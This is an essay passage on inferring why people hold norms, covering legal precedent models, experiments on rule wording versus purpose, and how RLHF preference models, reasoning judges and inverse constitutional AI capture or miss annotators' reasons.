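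In practice, the observer has to select the parts of the past that matter. Arnold and colleagues note that IRL doesn't provide a way to do this. A participant might do it in a few words, such as "it was the last one" or "it was my turn". So the reply is right that the limit lies in the features and not in rewards as such, but it doesn't explain how an observer could find the features that participants use.

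### Verdicts and reasons

Suppose an observer did find those features, and one of them, "leaves something for others", explained what guests do with apples, cake and the last free chair. A single weight on that feature would replace a long list of forbidden choices. This would be good evidence that the feature was close to the guests' own reason, and much better evidence than a reward function that fits only what they do with apples.

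Still, a feature can make a reward function more accurate without being anyone's reason for holding a norm. If the imagined one-shoe norm happened to keep the school open, a reward function that gave points for keeping it open might predict the town's conduct perfectly. It would describe the norm's function but not the parents' rationale, which was that siblings could share shoes.

The score a reward function assigns would not show why a person holds a norm. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes that researchers use "reward" for several things, including how desirable something is in itself, how useful it is for getting something else, and a biological signal that promotes learning or evolutionary success. Only some of these are considerations a person could have in mind.

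The defender could also reply that if histories include everything people say, a correct reward function must fit the explanations they give. Parents who say "so that they can share" are behaving differently from parents who say "so that the school stays open", and a rich enough reward function could score those two sentences differently. The observer could then find the parents' stated reason in the data, but would learn it by understanding what the parents said, and the scores would add nothing.

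## When does the reason decide how a norm applies to a new case?

Some parents might let children come to school in one shoe so that siblings can share a pair, and others might allow it to keep enrollment high enough for the school to stay open. The two groups would agree about most children, but they might disagree about an only child who arrives in one shoe, because this child has no sibling to share with but still counts toward enrollment. Neither group would have needed to think about its reason until such a child arrived.

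### One temple and 64 rules

Suppose a temple forbids photography, and an observer who can't read the sign at the door has to learn the norm from what the guards do. The observer records whether each visitor used a flash, whether worshippers were present, and whether the visitor made an image. So far, the guards have stopped only visitors who took flash pictures while people were praying, and have left alone only visitors who walked through an empty hall without using a flash or making an image.

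Each feature is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of case. The observer has seen two of them. The guards might forbid or permit each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the record. Some are odd, such as a rule under which setting off a flash without taking a picture is forbidden in an empty hall but permitted during prayers. The observer could exclude these by assuming that features only count against an act, so that adding one never makes a forbidden act permissible. Twenty rules meet this condition, and 18 of them fit the record, since the other two forbid everything or nothing.

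The temple's members might hold the norm because bright light fades the paintings, because photographers disturb worship, or because their religion forbids images of what the hall contains. In its simplest form, each rationale makes one feature decisive: the flash, the worshippers or the image. The rationales lead to the same verdict when all three features are present or all three are absent, which are the two types of case the observer has seen. They disagree in the other six combinations of features.

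| New case | Protect the paintings | Protect worship | Forbid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph without flash in an empty hall | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Sketching during prayers | Allowed | Forbidden if it disturbs people | Forbidden |
| Laser scan of the empty hall | Depends on whether the laser harms the paint | Allowed | Depends on whether a 3D model is an image |

Knowing the rationale is enough to know the answer for the photograph, but for the laser scan it may only show what people need to find out. Members who want to protect the paintings would ask a conservator about pigments, while members who object to images would ask a religious authority what counts as one. An observer who had learned the right verdict for all eight types of case still wouldn't know whom to ask about the scan.

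Two well-chosen observations are enough to separate the three rationales. If the guards stop someone taking a photograph without flash in an empty hall, only the ban on images fits. If they allow it, the observer can wait for someone to use flash in an empty hall. Stopping that visitor would suggest that the rule protects the paintings, and allowing the photograph would suggest that it protects worship.

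But these observations wouldn't identify the rule. If the guards allow the photograph without flash and stop the one with it, eight of the 18 rules still fit. One of these forbids a flash only when the visitor also makes an image. Another forbids any flash and, during prayers, any image-making. The observer infers "protect the paintings" only because the list of candidate rationales was so short.

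Suppose the observer has seen all eight types of case, and only the flash turned out to matter. Then a visitor arrives with a laser scanner. Using a laser is a fourth feature, absent from every earlier case, so there are eight new types of case and 2⁸ = 256 rules that fit what the observer has seen. If features can only count against an act, six of those rules remain. The laser might make no difference, or make an act wrong always, only during prayers, only when the visitor makes an image, only when both conditions hold, or only when at least one does.

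Every new case has some feature that no earlier case had, such as the color of the visitor's bag. Observers need a basis for ignoring most of these features, and a rationale can provide one. Someone who knows that the norm protects the paintings can ignore the bag and investigate the laser. They might also recognize an exception for a conservator who uses one flash to document damage before repairing it. The assumption that features only count against an act would have ruled out that exception.

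### What a stated reason adds to an outcome

Courts have a richer record than the temple's observer, because judges usually explain their decisions. In common-law systems such as England's, a court generally has to follow an earlier decision if the facts are the same in all relevant respects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes how much lawyers disagree about what makes two cases relevantly the same. The philosopher John Horty has developed two formal models of precedent. In the result model, only the outcome binds later courts, given the facts of the case, while in the reason model the reason the court gave binds them too.

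*Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the models with a dispute over trade secrets. Each relevant fact, called a factor, favors either the plaintiff (π) or the defendant (δ). In the earlier case, the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff (π1), and the plaintiff had taken security measures (π3). In the defendant's favor, the information was available elsewhere (δ1), and the plaintiff had voluntarily disclosed the secret to outsiders (δ3). The court found for the plaintiff and gave the deception (π1) as its reason.

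Suppose a new case contains only π1 and δ1. Under the result model, the earlier outcome shows that π1 and π3 together outweigh δ1 and δ3 together. The plaintiff must win again only if the new case is at least as strong for the plaintiff, meaning it has all the plaintiff's old factors and no new ones for the defendant. This plaintiff took no security measures. The defendant's case is also weaker without the disclosure, but the security measures may have mattered more, so the court may decide either way.

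Under the reason model, the earlier decision shows that π1 alone outweighs δ1 and δ3 together. π1 must then also outweigh δ1 alone, so the plaintiff has to win. A court that found for the defendant would be giving δ1 more weight than π1, which contradicts the precedent.

| Factors in the new case | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| π1, π3, δ1 | Plaintiff must win | Plaintiff must win |
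| π1, δ1 | Open | Plaintiff must win |
| π1, π3, δ1, δ2 | Open | Open |

In the last row, δ2 means a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. No court has weighed this factor yet, so under either model the new court can distinguish the precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ.

Liu and colleagues express both models as classifiers, which are functions from features to outcomes. To represent the reason model, they record the precedent as if the plaintiff had won with π1 alone against both of the defendant's factors. A stated reason therefore works like a verdict in an additional case that never came to court. They also require that adding to the winner's factors or removing some of the loser's not change the outcome, a condition much like the one that cut the temple's rules from 64 to 18.

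The same method shows what a visitor learns when a temple guard says, "I stopped you because of the flash." Under the reason model, the guard has in effect ruled that a flash is forbidden even in an empty hall and even if nobody makes an image. Only five of the 18 rules forbid a flash in that case. Of those five, three permit a photograph without flash in an empty hall and two forbid it. The guard has given one sufficient reason for stopping a visitor without denying that there are others. To be sure that the photograph is allowed, the visitor would have to know that the flash is the guards' only objection.

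A reason in Horty's sense also contains less than a rationale. It is a set of facts, such as the flash or the deception, and leaves out why those facts matter. "Because of the flash" doesn't cover a laser, but "because light fades the paintings" might.

To apply a past decision to a new case, lawyers have to decide how broadly to describe its facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail inside. The court held the manufacturer liable to the drinker, although they had no contract. The ginger beer was a beverage, but also a consumable, an article for human use, and a thing that could injure someone if its maker was negligent. Each description extends the decision to a different range of products, and lawyers usually have to read the court's reasoning as a whole to choose between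 them.

### Can later courts empty a reason of its force?

Later courts don't always accept the reason an earlier court gave. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, imagines a court ruling that an airline discriminated against a passenger by refusing to carry a dog, because the dog was an assistance animal. The dog was also on a leash, but the court didn't rely on this. A later court that doesn't want to protect passengers with unleashed dogs could reinterpret the decision as depending on both facts. The first passenger would still have won, but a later passenger with an unleashed assistance dog might lose.

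If courts can freely change the stated reasons for earlier decisions, they can expand every reason until it includes all the facts that favored the winner. Mullins proves that the reason model would then require the same decisions as the result model. In the trade-secrets example, a court could change the reason from π1 to π1 and π3 together, which would leave it free to decide the new case for the defendant.

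Facts that come in degrees cause a similar collapse. In *Modifying the reason model*, Horty (2020) acknowledges that his extension of the reason model to such facts unexpectedly became equivalent to the result model. For example, suppose the plaintiff's security measures rated 8 out of 10 in the earlier case and 7 in the new one. The defendant can now argue that security was no better than 7. That wasn't true in the earlier case, so it counts as a new reason, and the court may rely on it however small the difference is.

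Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, shows that the models can collapse even when every factor is either present or absent. Much depends on whether one side's case can weaken without strengthening the other's. If a lack of security measures counts as a factor for the defendant, the case with π1 and δ1 includes a new factor in the defendant's favor, and the court can distinguish the precedent.

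One reply is that a missing fact doesn't always help the other side. Mullins points out that bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against a defendant, but not bribing anyone doesn't count in their favor. Broughton adds that learning there was no bribe may make a win for the defendant more likely without giving the court a reason to decide that way. Horty proposes a stricter model for facts that come in degrees. As Broughton describes it, a decision under this model can conflict with a precedent even when the new case offers new reasons for the other side.

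Mullins replies that reinterpretation is closer to overruling a precedent than to distinguishing it. Distinguishing adds information about which reasons outweigh which, while reinterpretation removes some of that information, so perhaps only courts with the power to overrule should be able to reinterpret. The facts and outcomes of earlier cases still bind those courts.

A reason is also harder to reinterpret when courts repeat it. Suppose another passenger buys a ticket for their dog but doesn't use a leash, and a second court rules for them because the dog is an assistance animal. The reason in that case can't have been "an assistance animal on a leash". A later court could still limit the first precedent to assistance animals on a leash and the second to assistance animals with a ticket, but Mullins thinks this would look opportunistic.

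This last reply seems the most useful for anyone learning a norm from stated reasons. A visitor who hears a guard mention the flash once may wonder whether the guard was also taking the prayers for granted, but that doubt disappears if guards give the same reason in empty halls and full ones. However, Mullins treats the pressure for consistency as an informal constraint and concedes that a court could formally ignore it. A stated reason thus has force in new cases only to the extent that other members of the group keep accepting it.

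### How people weigh wording against purpose

So far, the temple's members have applied their norm by asking what it is for. But that purpose can conflict with the wording of the sign at the door. If the norm is meant to protect the paintings, a photograph taken without flash breaks the wording but does no harm to the purpose. If it is meant to prevent people from making images, a sketch defeats the purpose even though it complies with the wording.

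Hart, who distinguished rules from habits by their internal aspect, debated such conflicts with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in 1958. Their example was a rule forbidding vehicles in a park. Hart thought the wording alone excluded an ordinary car but left room for argument about roller skates. Fuller asked about a working Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought nobody could tell whether even a car broke the rule without considering the rule's purpose. He meant the moral goal the rule serves, not what the rule-maker had in mind, so his "purpose" is closer to a justification than to a held reason.

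Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how people apply rules. In one study, 200 volunteers each judged four cases, one for each of four rules. The person in each case violated both the rule's wording and its purpose, only one of them, or neither. One rule banned shoes from a house to keep it clean. Trying on brand-new shoes indoors violates only the wording of that rule, while walking in with muddy bare feet violates only its purpose.

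*Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models* (Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with 119 people, who each judged 96 cases and had eight seconds for each. The table shows how often participants in each study judged that the person in the case had broken the rule.

| What the person broke | Struchiner and colleagues | Engelmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
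| Wording and purpose | 93% | 95% |
| Wording only | 62% | 65% |
| Purpose only | 22% | 26% |
| Neither | 4% | 4% |

Wording affected people's answers more than purpose did, but purpose also made a clear difference. About half of Struchiner and colleagues' volunteers had legal training, and their answers followed the same pattern. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiment, people typically took about 2.3 seconds to answer when wording and purpose led to the same answer. They took 3.0 seconds when an act broke only the wording and 2.7 when it broke only the purpose. This suggests that many people considered both even when they followed only one.

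The weight people give to wording also depends on what else the researchers ask. In another study by Struchiner and colleagues, 364 people rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. When the researchers didn't ask about blame, acts that broke only the wording scored 3.46, and acts that broke only the purpose scored 3.54. When they also asked whether the person was morally blameworthy, the scores were 4.58 for wording and 3.45 for purpose. People who can express disapproval separately may feel freer to answer the question about the rule literally. That can't be the whole explanation, because Engelmann and colleagues asked only whether the person had broken the rule and still found a strong preference for wording. Their participants saw every kind of case under each rule, which may have drawn attention to the difference between wording and purpose.

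People can depart from a rule's wording for reasons other than its stated purpose. Struchiner and colleagues also asked 272 volunteers about a restaurant that banned dogs to stop them from bothering customers. Of those who judged each case, 90% thought a quiet dog in a purse broke the rule, but only 48% thought a guide dog did. Participants rated the two dogs as almost equally unlikely to bother anyone, so the restaurant's purpose doesn't explain the gap. They may have been thinking about the guide dog's owner, whom neither the rule nor its purpose mentions.

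*Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that helps to show whose reasons people apply. Law students in Ireland (127 of them) rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule that had either a good or a bad purpose. For example, a king sets a speed limit of 30 km/h either to make the roads safer or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. Going against a good purpose raised the rating by about 2 points, while going against a bad one raised it by 0.35, which was not statistically significant. The students knew the rule-maker's purpose in both versions but gave it much weight only when it was good.

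In another experiment, with 168 students, even unrelated misconduct affected the verdict. When an act broke only the wording of a rule, the average rating was 2.60 if the person had otherwise behaved well and 4.37 if the person was blameworthy for something else, such as mistreating a guide dog. Later studies in the same paper found that people departed from the wording more under time pressure than when they had time to reflect.

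These results complicate any claim that people extend a norm by consulting its rationale. Participants who seem to follow the rule-maker's reason may be following their own moral judgment, which coincides with that reason when the purpose is good. However, the students were outsiders judging imaginary kings, and people who hold a norm usually approve of their own reason for it, so the finding is a clearer warning for outsiders. A visitor who sees no harm in images may sincerely think that a photograph without flash respects the spirit of the temple's rule, even after hearing that the temple forbids images.

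Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, found that a preference for a law's wording over its purpose was the dominant tendency across 15 countries, although its strength varied markedly. In one of the cases, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law intended to prevent accidents punishes any driver whose breath shows a trace of alcohol. The wording covers a driver who has used mouthwash but not one who has taken ecstasy, even though driving on ecstasy defeats the law's purpose. Legal experts followed the wording more than laypeople did because they were more willing to set aside their moral view of the act.

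Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that participants held people culpable for violating a law's perceived intention even when they hadn't technically broken the law. An observer who counted all disapproval as evidence of a broken rule would therefore learn a broader rule than the one people would state.

The same choice arises when people label data to train machines. *Judging facts, judging norms* describes an experiment with invented rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments, each based on three factual features. Some labelers recorded only whether each feature was present, and the researchers inferred from their answers whether the item broke the rule. Others judged directly whether it broke the rule. The paper argues that machines meant to judge people need a modified labeling method. If labelers give weight to anything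 besides the listed features, as the volunteers apparently did with the guide dog, the two methods will produce different training data.

### When the rationale makes no difference

People don't need to know the reason for a norm to apply it in familiar cases. A guard who sees a flash during prayers can stop the photographer as every guard has before, and a machine trained on earlier cases could do the same. The reason is also unnecessary in a new case if every plausible reason leads to the same verdict. Filming a crowded temple service under floodlights would be new, but it would threaten the paintings, disturb the worship and violate the ban on images. An observer would still need a list of the plausible reasons to know that they all lead to the same verdict.

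The reason for a pure convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, does little to determine how it applies to a new case. If someone invents a new piece of cutlery, the reason doesn't fix where it goes, and any place will do if everyone chooses the same one.

Rules that have a further purpose can also coordinate people, which gives people a reason to follow the wording. Hannikainen and colleagues had pairs of people interpret rules without communicating, and rewarded them for giving the same answer. The reward made participants keep more closely to the literal meaning, which people can often agree on even when they disagree about the rule's purpose.

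Struchiner and colleagues, drawing on the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, list other advantages of following the wording. Decisions take less time and fewer resources, people can predict them, and officials make fewer mistakes than they would by working out the best answer each time. The temple's guards might stop every photographer for such reasons, perhaps because they can't tell whether a camera's flash is off or are tired of arguing about it. They would then forbid a photograph without flash in an empty hall, even though the norm exists only to protect the paintings and everyone knows this photograph wouldn't harm them.

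Knowing why people hold a norm is therefore not always enough to predict how they will apply it. An observer also has to know how far they let the reason override the wording, which can differ between two temples that post the same sign to protect their paintings. Arnold and colleagues' proposal to give machines explicit logical rules would suit a temple that allows no exceptions. In a temple where guards can use discretion, a robot given only the rule would turn away the conservator who had come to repair the paintings, even though the rule is meant to protect them.

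## Do preference comparisons carry the reasons behind them?

A temple guard who stops a visitor from taking a photo can add "because of the flash". When AI developers ask people which of two chatbot answers is better, they usually record only the two answers and the choice, not the reason for it. Developers train a preference model on many such choices and then use its scores to train the chatbot, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

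### How a choice becomes a score

A preference model gives each answer a score. The usual way to turn two scores into a probability is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score A − score B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities.

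Each recorded choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If someone chose A, the penalty is 0.13 when the model scores A 2 points higher than the other option and 2.13 when it scores A 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to make the total penalty small. The penalty does not depend on why the person chose A.

Suppose Ana values accurate answers, Ben values long ones, and Cleo values both equally. Each pair they see contains a long, accurate answer and a short, inaccurate one. If a person gives weight a to accuracy and weight l to length, the long, accurate answer scores a + l higher than the other. With weights of (2, 0) for Ana, (0, 2) for Ben and (1, 1) for Cleo, all three choose the long, accurate answer 88% of the time, so their records look the same. Any other two weights that add up to 2 would fit these choices equally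 well.

The weights matter when a short, accurate answer is compared with a long, inaccurate one. The accurate answer now leads by a − l, so Ana chooses it 88% of the time, Cleo 50% and Ben 12%.

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues produced this kind of failure with a simulated robot arm. The correct choice was always the attempt that picked up the larger of two cubes, and in the training data the larger cube was always red. The preference model ranked 98% of new pairs correctly when the colors stayed the same, but only 54% after the researchers swapped them. A version that learned from images ranked only 17% correctly after the swap, so it favored the smaller cube in about five pairs out of six.

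### Correct choices with the wrong reasons

Many preference models produce only a score, but generative reward models also generate written reasons before a verdict. Researchers can compare these reasons with the ones people give.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measure how well a model's reasons for a preference match an expert's, which they call rationale consistency. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose between two answers and explained their choices. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept the cases with three to seven points. They then asked each model to list a fixed number of reasons, such as five, and choose an answer. Another language model paired reasons across the two lists, using each at most once, and scored each pair from 0 to 1. Rationale consistency is the average share of the expert's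 points that the model recovers.

In one case, a user wanted ads for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 and the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress. The expert chose answer B over answer A and made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini also chose B. o3 made three of the expert's points, but o3-mini made none and praised B for its emoji and for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters.

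Over the whole test, these two models chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro from 2025, was only about 0.4.

A model can score 0.4 even when fewer than 60% of its reasons are wrong. If it may list only five reasons, it can recover at most 71% of an expert's seven points, and it gets no credit for a good reason that the expert didn't mention. A second expert might not score 1 either. In a separate test on creative writing, three people annotated each of 350 examples, and the researchers dropped 143 because the annotators disagreed. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative than the score of 0.4, since both models were scored against the same lists.

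The paper calls such gaps "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that hides its real aims during training. But o3-mini may only have picked up on superficial features that often accompany better answers, and the test doesn't show that it was hiding anything.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a model's correct choice between two answers came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model trained to judge answers. In one of their examples, a model correctly prefers one of two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It says that both are factually correct and that the better one has a clearer structure. The human critic preferred the same answer because the other contained historical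 errors.

A language model scores a model-written critique by extracting the core arguments from it and from the human critique, leaving out quibbles. It then calculates F1, which combines the share of the human's points that appear in the model's critique with the share of the model's points that appear in the human's. When the researchers used this score in training, they counted a critique as sound only if it scored above 0.5. If each critique makes two core points and they share one, F1 is exactly 0.5, so the model's critique fails even if its other point is true.

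The researchers checked the method on 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. With Gemini 2.5 Pro doing the comparison, the method matched 45 of their labels. When they asked Gemini directly whether each critique was correct, its answers matched only 36.

In tests on mathematics problems, models' correct answers very rarely came with invalid solutions. It's hard to reach the right number by accident, but a guess between two answers is right half the time. A judge that understood 60% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would choose correctly 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices would be luck. Those figures are close to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose correctly 82% of the time on HelpSteer3. This doesn't show that Gemini was guessing, since relying on length or layout could produce similar figures.

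Both teams work at Alibaba and used HelpSteer3, so their results are not fully independent. Both also score models against the explanations experts wrote for their choices. If an expert chose an answer for its tone but wrote about its accuracy, a model would score well by giving accuracy as its reason.

### What training on reasons changed

In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, rewarding a judge model only for correct choices made its reasons less like people's, lowering rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Training can therefore improve a model's predictions of people's choices while making it worse at explaining them.

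The researchers then multiplied the reward for a correct choice by a score for matching the expert's points. This raised rationale consistency to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. It also improved the choices. The larger of two judges averaged 84.6% on two benchmarks, compared with 80.3% when the researchers rewarded only its choices. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the judge began to make choices that contradicted its reasons.

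Rationale consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25 on creative writing, which was outside the training data. The judge may have learned mostly what HelpSteer3's experts tend to mention, and less about how to find the reasons behind an unfamiliar kind of choice.

Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for critiques that resembled human ones, but only when its choice was also correct. It chose more accurately on all seven test sets than a judge trained without this reward. Its critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained on choices alone. It used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained a second model to predict a critique's score when no human critique was available.

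### Looking for principles in the choices

Most preference datasets contain no explanations, so some researchers try to recover principles from the choices. In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this process. They look for the constitution c, with at most n principles, that achieves

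max agreement(p₀, p_M(c)),

where p₀ is the set of choices people made and p_M(c) is the set that a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of choices that are the same.

Their algorithm has five steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model sees a pair of answers and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs.
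2. **Cluster.** The algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. **Sample.** It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and says which answer the principle favors, or that it isn't relevant.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops principles that don't help to predict people's choices or that apply to less than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top n.

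A language model then uses the finished constitution to try to reproduce people's choices. In the larger experiments, these include choices that the algorithm hasn't seen.

The researchers first tried this on choices they had generated from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to the original rules. On human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset, GPT-4o matched people's preferences about as well without a constitution as with one. When the researchers reversed every choice, so that people appeared to prefer the worse answers, a constitution raised GPT-4o's agreement with the reversed choices from 27% to 66%.

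### What a high reconstruction score shows

The reversed choices are good evidence that a constitution can contain information about a dataset. But a high score can still be weak evidence of people's reasons. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the original AlpacaEval choices, so a constitution could score well on them just by leaving most of GPT-4o's judgments unchanged.

The score also can't distinguish between principles that favor the same answers. On the pairs that Ana, Ben and Cleo saw, "choose the more accurate answer" and "choose the longer answer" would each match 88% of each person's choices. Findeis and colleagues say that a well-performing constitution is rarely unique, and that a principle's success doesn't mean the annotators used it. Their software displays a warning whenever it generates a constitution.

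One of their principles reads, "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity." It applied to about 97% of the pairs in two large datasets and matched about 57% of the choices there. Hardly anyone would give this as a reason for choosing an answer. Annotators may have wanted more detail or taken length as a sign of effort. The principle is an etic description because a language model supplied its categories. It would become emic only if the annotators agreed with it.

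The researchers also generated constitutions for two groups of people born in different regions. One group seemed to prefer concise answers, and the other often seemed to prefer more detail. The researchers generated these constitutions from only 30 and 80 pairs, and tested each on the same pairs. They warn that when several explanations fit, someone could pick the one that supports a prejudice about a group.

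A constitution also leaves open how to combine its principles. Suppose its principles favor answers that are accurate, short and friendly. One answer is short and friendly but wrong, and another is accurate but long and unfriendly. Choosing the answer that satisfies more principles would select the wrong one, but putting accuracy first would select the accurate one.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compared two ways of applying the same principles, a language model that could weigh them freely and a simple majority vote. The two chose the same answer only 73% of the time. The language model matched people's choices slightly more often (64.5% compared with 60.7%), but some of that accuracy may come from criteria that aren't in the constitution.

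Different models can apply even a single principle differently. When two models both marked a principle as applying to a pair, they matched on which answer it favored roughly 73% of the time. Repeated runs of the same model matched about 81% of the time. Clifford and colleagues then rewrote weak principles using examples where those principles had failed. This raised the language model's agreement with the majority vote to 78%, but raised its agreement with people by only about one percentage point. They also found that quite different constitutions could reconstruct the choices equally well.

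A high score on unseen pairs shows that a constitution and a particular judge can together predict similar choices, while a low score is a reason to doubt that they give a complete account. When several constitutions score well, the scores don't show which of them, if any, the annotators would recognize as their own.

### Describing what the data contain

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) start with the differences between the answers instead of asking a language model to explain each choice. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that here describes each pair using about four of 32 possible features. A language model names each feature, for example "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong, and another model checks that the name fits other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's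 chance of being chosen when length stays the same.

This method separates the preferences that a dataset could measure from those that people expressed. For example, if both answers in every pair are equally formal, no number of choices can show whether people like formality. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) examines the features that a preference model uses, such as one for calculation and programming and one for ethical themes. Its results describe what the trained model rewards, which may differ from what the annotators had in mind.

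The features found by Movva and colleagues captured about two thirds of an ordinary preference model's improvement over chance. They also revealed conflicts between datasets. For example, Reddit users tended to favor jokes, while annotators in some other datasets tended to vote against them.

A correct description of people's preferences can suggest the wrong reason for them. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. The drop could be misread as hostility to environmental concerns, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. A preference model could learn that hostility and mark down answers about sustainability even when a user wanted them.

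Some of the annotators had explained their choices, and the researchers compared 5,000 of the explanations with the features. About 60% matched at least one of the roughly four features active in the pair of answers, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. This is encouraging, but an active feature describes how two answers differ, whether or not the difference affected the choice. The result is better evidence that the features resemble the annotators' vocabulary than that the regression found their reasons. The researchers say they can't be sure the features caused anyone's choice.

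### Comparisons that could separate the reasons

Developers can collect choices that distinguish between these accounts, most directly by showing people pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. The table shows how often Ana, Ben and Cleo would choose the answer with the feature.

| Difference between the answers | Ana (accuracy) | Ben (length) | Cleo (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is both accurate and longer | 88% | 88% | 88% |
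| Only one is accurate, and both are equally long | 88% | 50% | 73% |
| One is longer, and both are accurate | 50% | 88% | 73% |

Language models can easily produce such pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to improve or worsen a single quality of an answer, and adds pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, labeled as ties. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the winning answer to neutralize its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, then checks whether the preference model still ranks it first.

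These methods can stop a model from rewarding length, but they don't reveal whether the annotators cared about it, because the designer decides in advance that length is irrelevant. If Ben made the original choices, the methods would replace his reason with the designer's. To learn whether length mattered to Ben, someone would have to show him the rewritten pairs and record his choices.

Ordinary data collection often mixes together the possible reasons for a preference. According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), developers often gather comparisons opportunistically, by having users type a query and pick one of two answers. If people who ask medical questions also tend to like cautious answers, a model trained on their choices can't separate the effect of the topic from that of the person. The paper also examines a dataset with separate collections for helpfulness and harmlessness.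 An augmented version labels the texts in each collection for both goals, so the kind of prompt no longer determines which goal the labels reflect.

A record of who made each choice would help too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the standard formula assumes all annotators share the same preferences. Suppose half the annotators are like Ana and half like Ben. When only accuracy differs, they choose the accurate answer 69% of the time on average, which is hard to distinguish from Cleo's 73%. If each choice were linked to its annotator, the two groups would be easy to tell apart. Movva and colleagues used such links in Community Alignment and estimated that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists, although most preferred lists.

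Some choices may have no stable reason behind them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators sometimes answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever stands out. They recommend repeating some questions later, rewording others and varying the order of the answers. In one of the two datasets they examined, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

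Developers can also ask annotators which feature mattered. In the robot experiment, Hwang and colleagues attached the reason "the cube is larger" to each choice. They trained the model so that the part of its representation related to this reason had to explain the choice. After the colors changed, the model ranked 82% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% for a model that learned the same two tasks without reasons. A simpler way of adding the reasons reached only 62%, so the training method mattered as well as the extra information. Attaching reasons to a quarter of the choices still gave 78%. However, the researchers generated both the choices and the reasons by computer, so every reason was true and named the feature that mattered, whereas annotators' reasons may be vaguer.

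Even a well-controlled comparison may show only which feature affects a choice, not why the chooser cares about that feature. Suppose Ben can't check facts and takes length as a sign that the writer was careful. He would choose the longer of two accurate answers, and so would someone who enjoys reading. If a trusted fact-checker had approved both answers, Ben might stop caring about length, while the person who enjoys reading would still choose the longer one. A designer could test for this difference, but would first have to think of Ben's reason.

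Asking Ben might be quicker, provided he and the designer use words the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each annotator could answer consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't reveal the difference. The designer would have to ask each of them what "helpful" means.

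## Can asking people, or reading what they write, supply the reasons?

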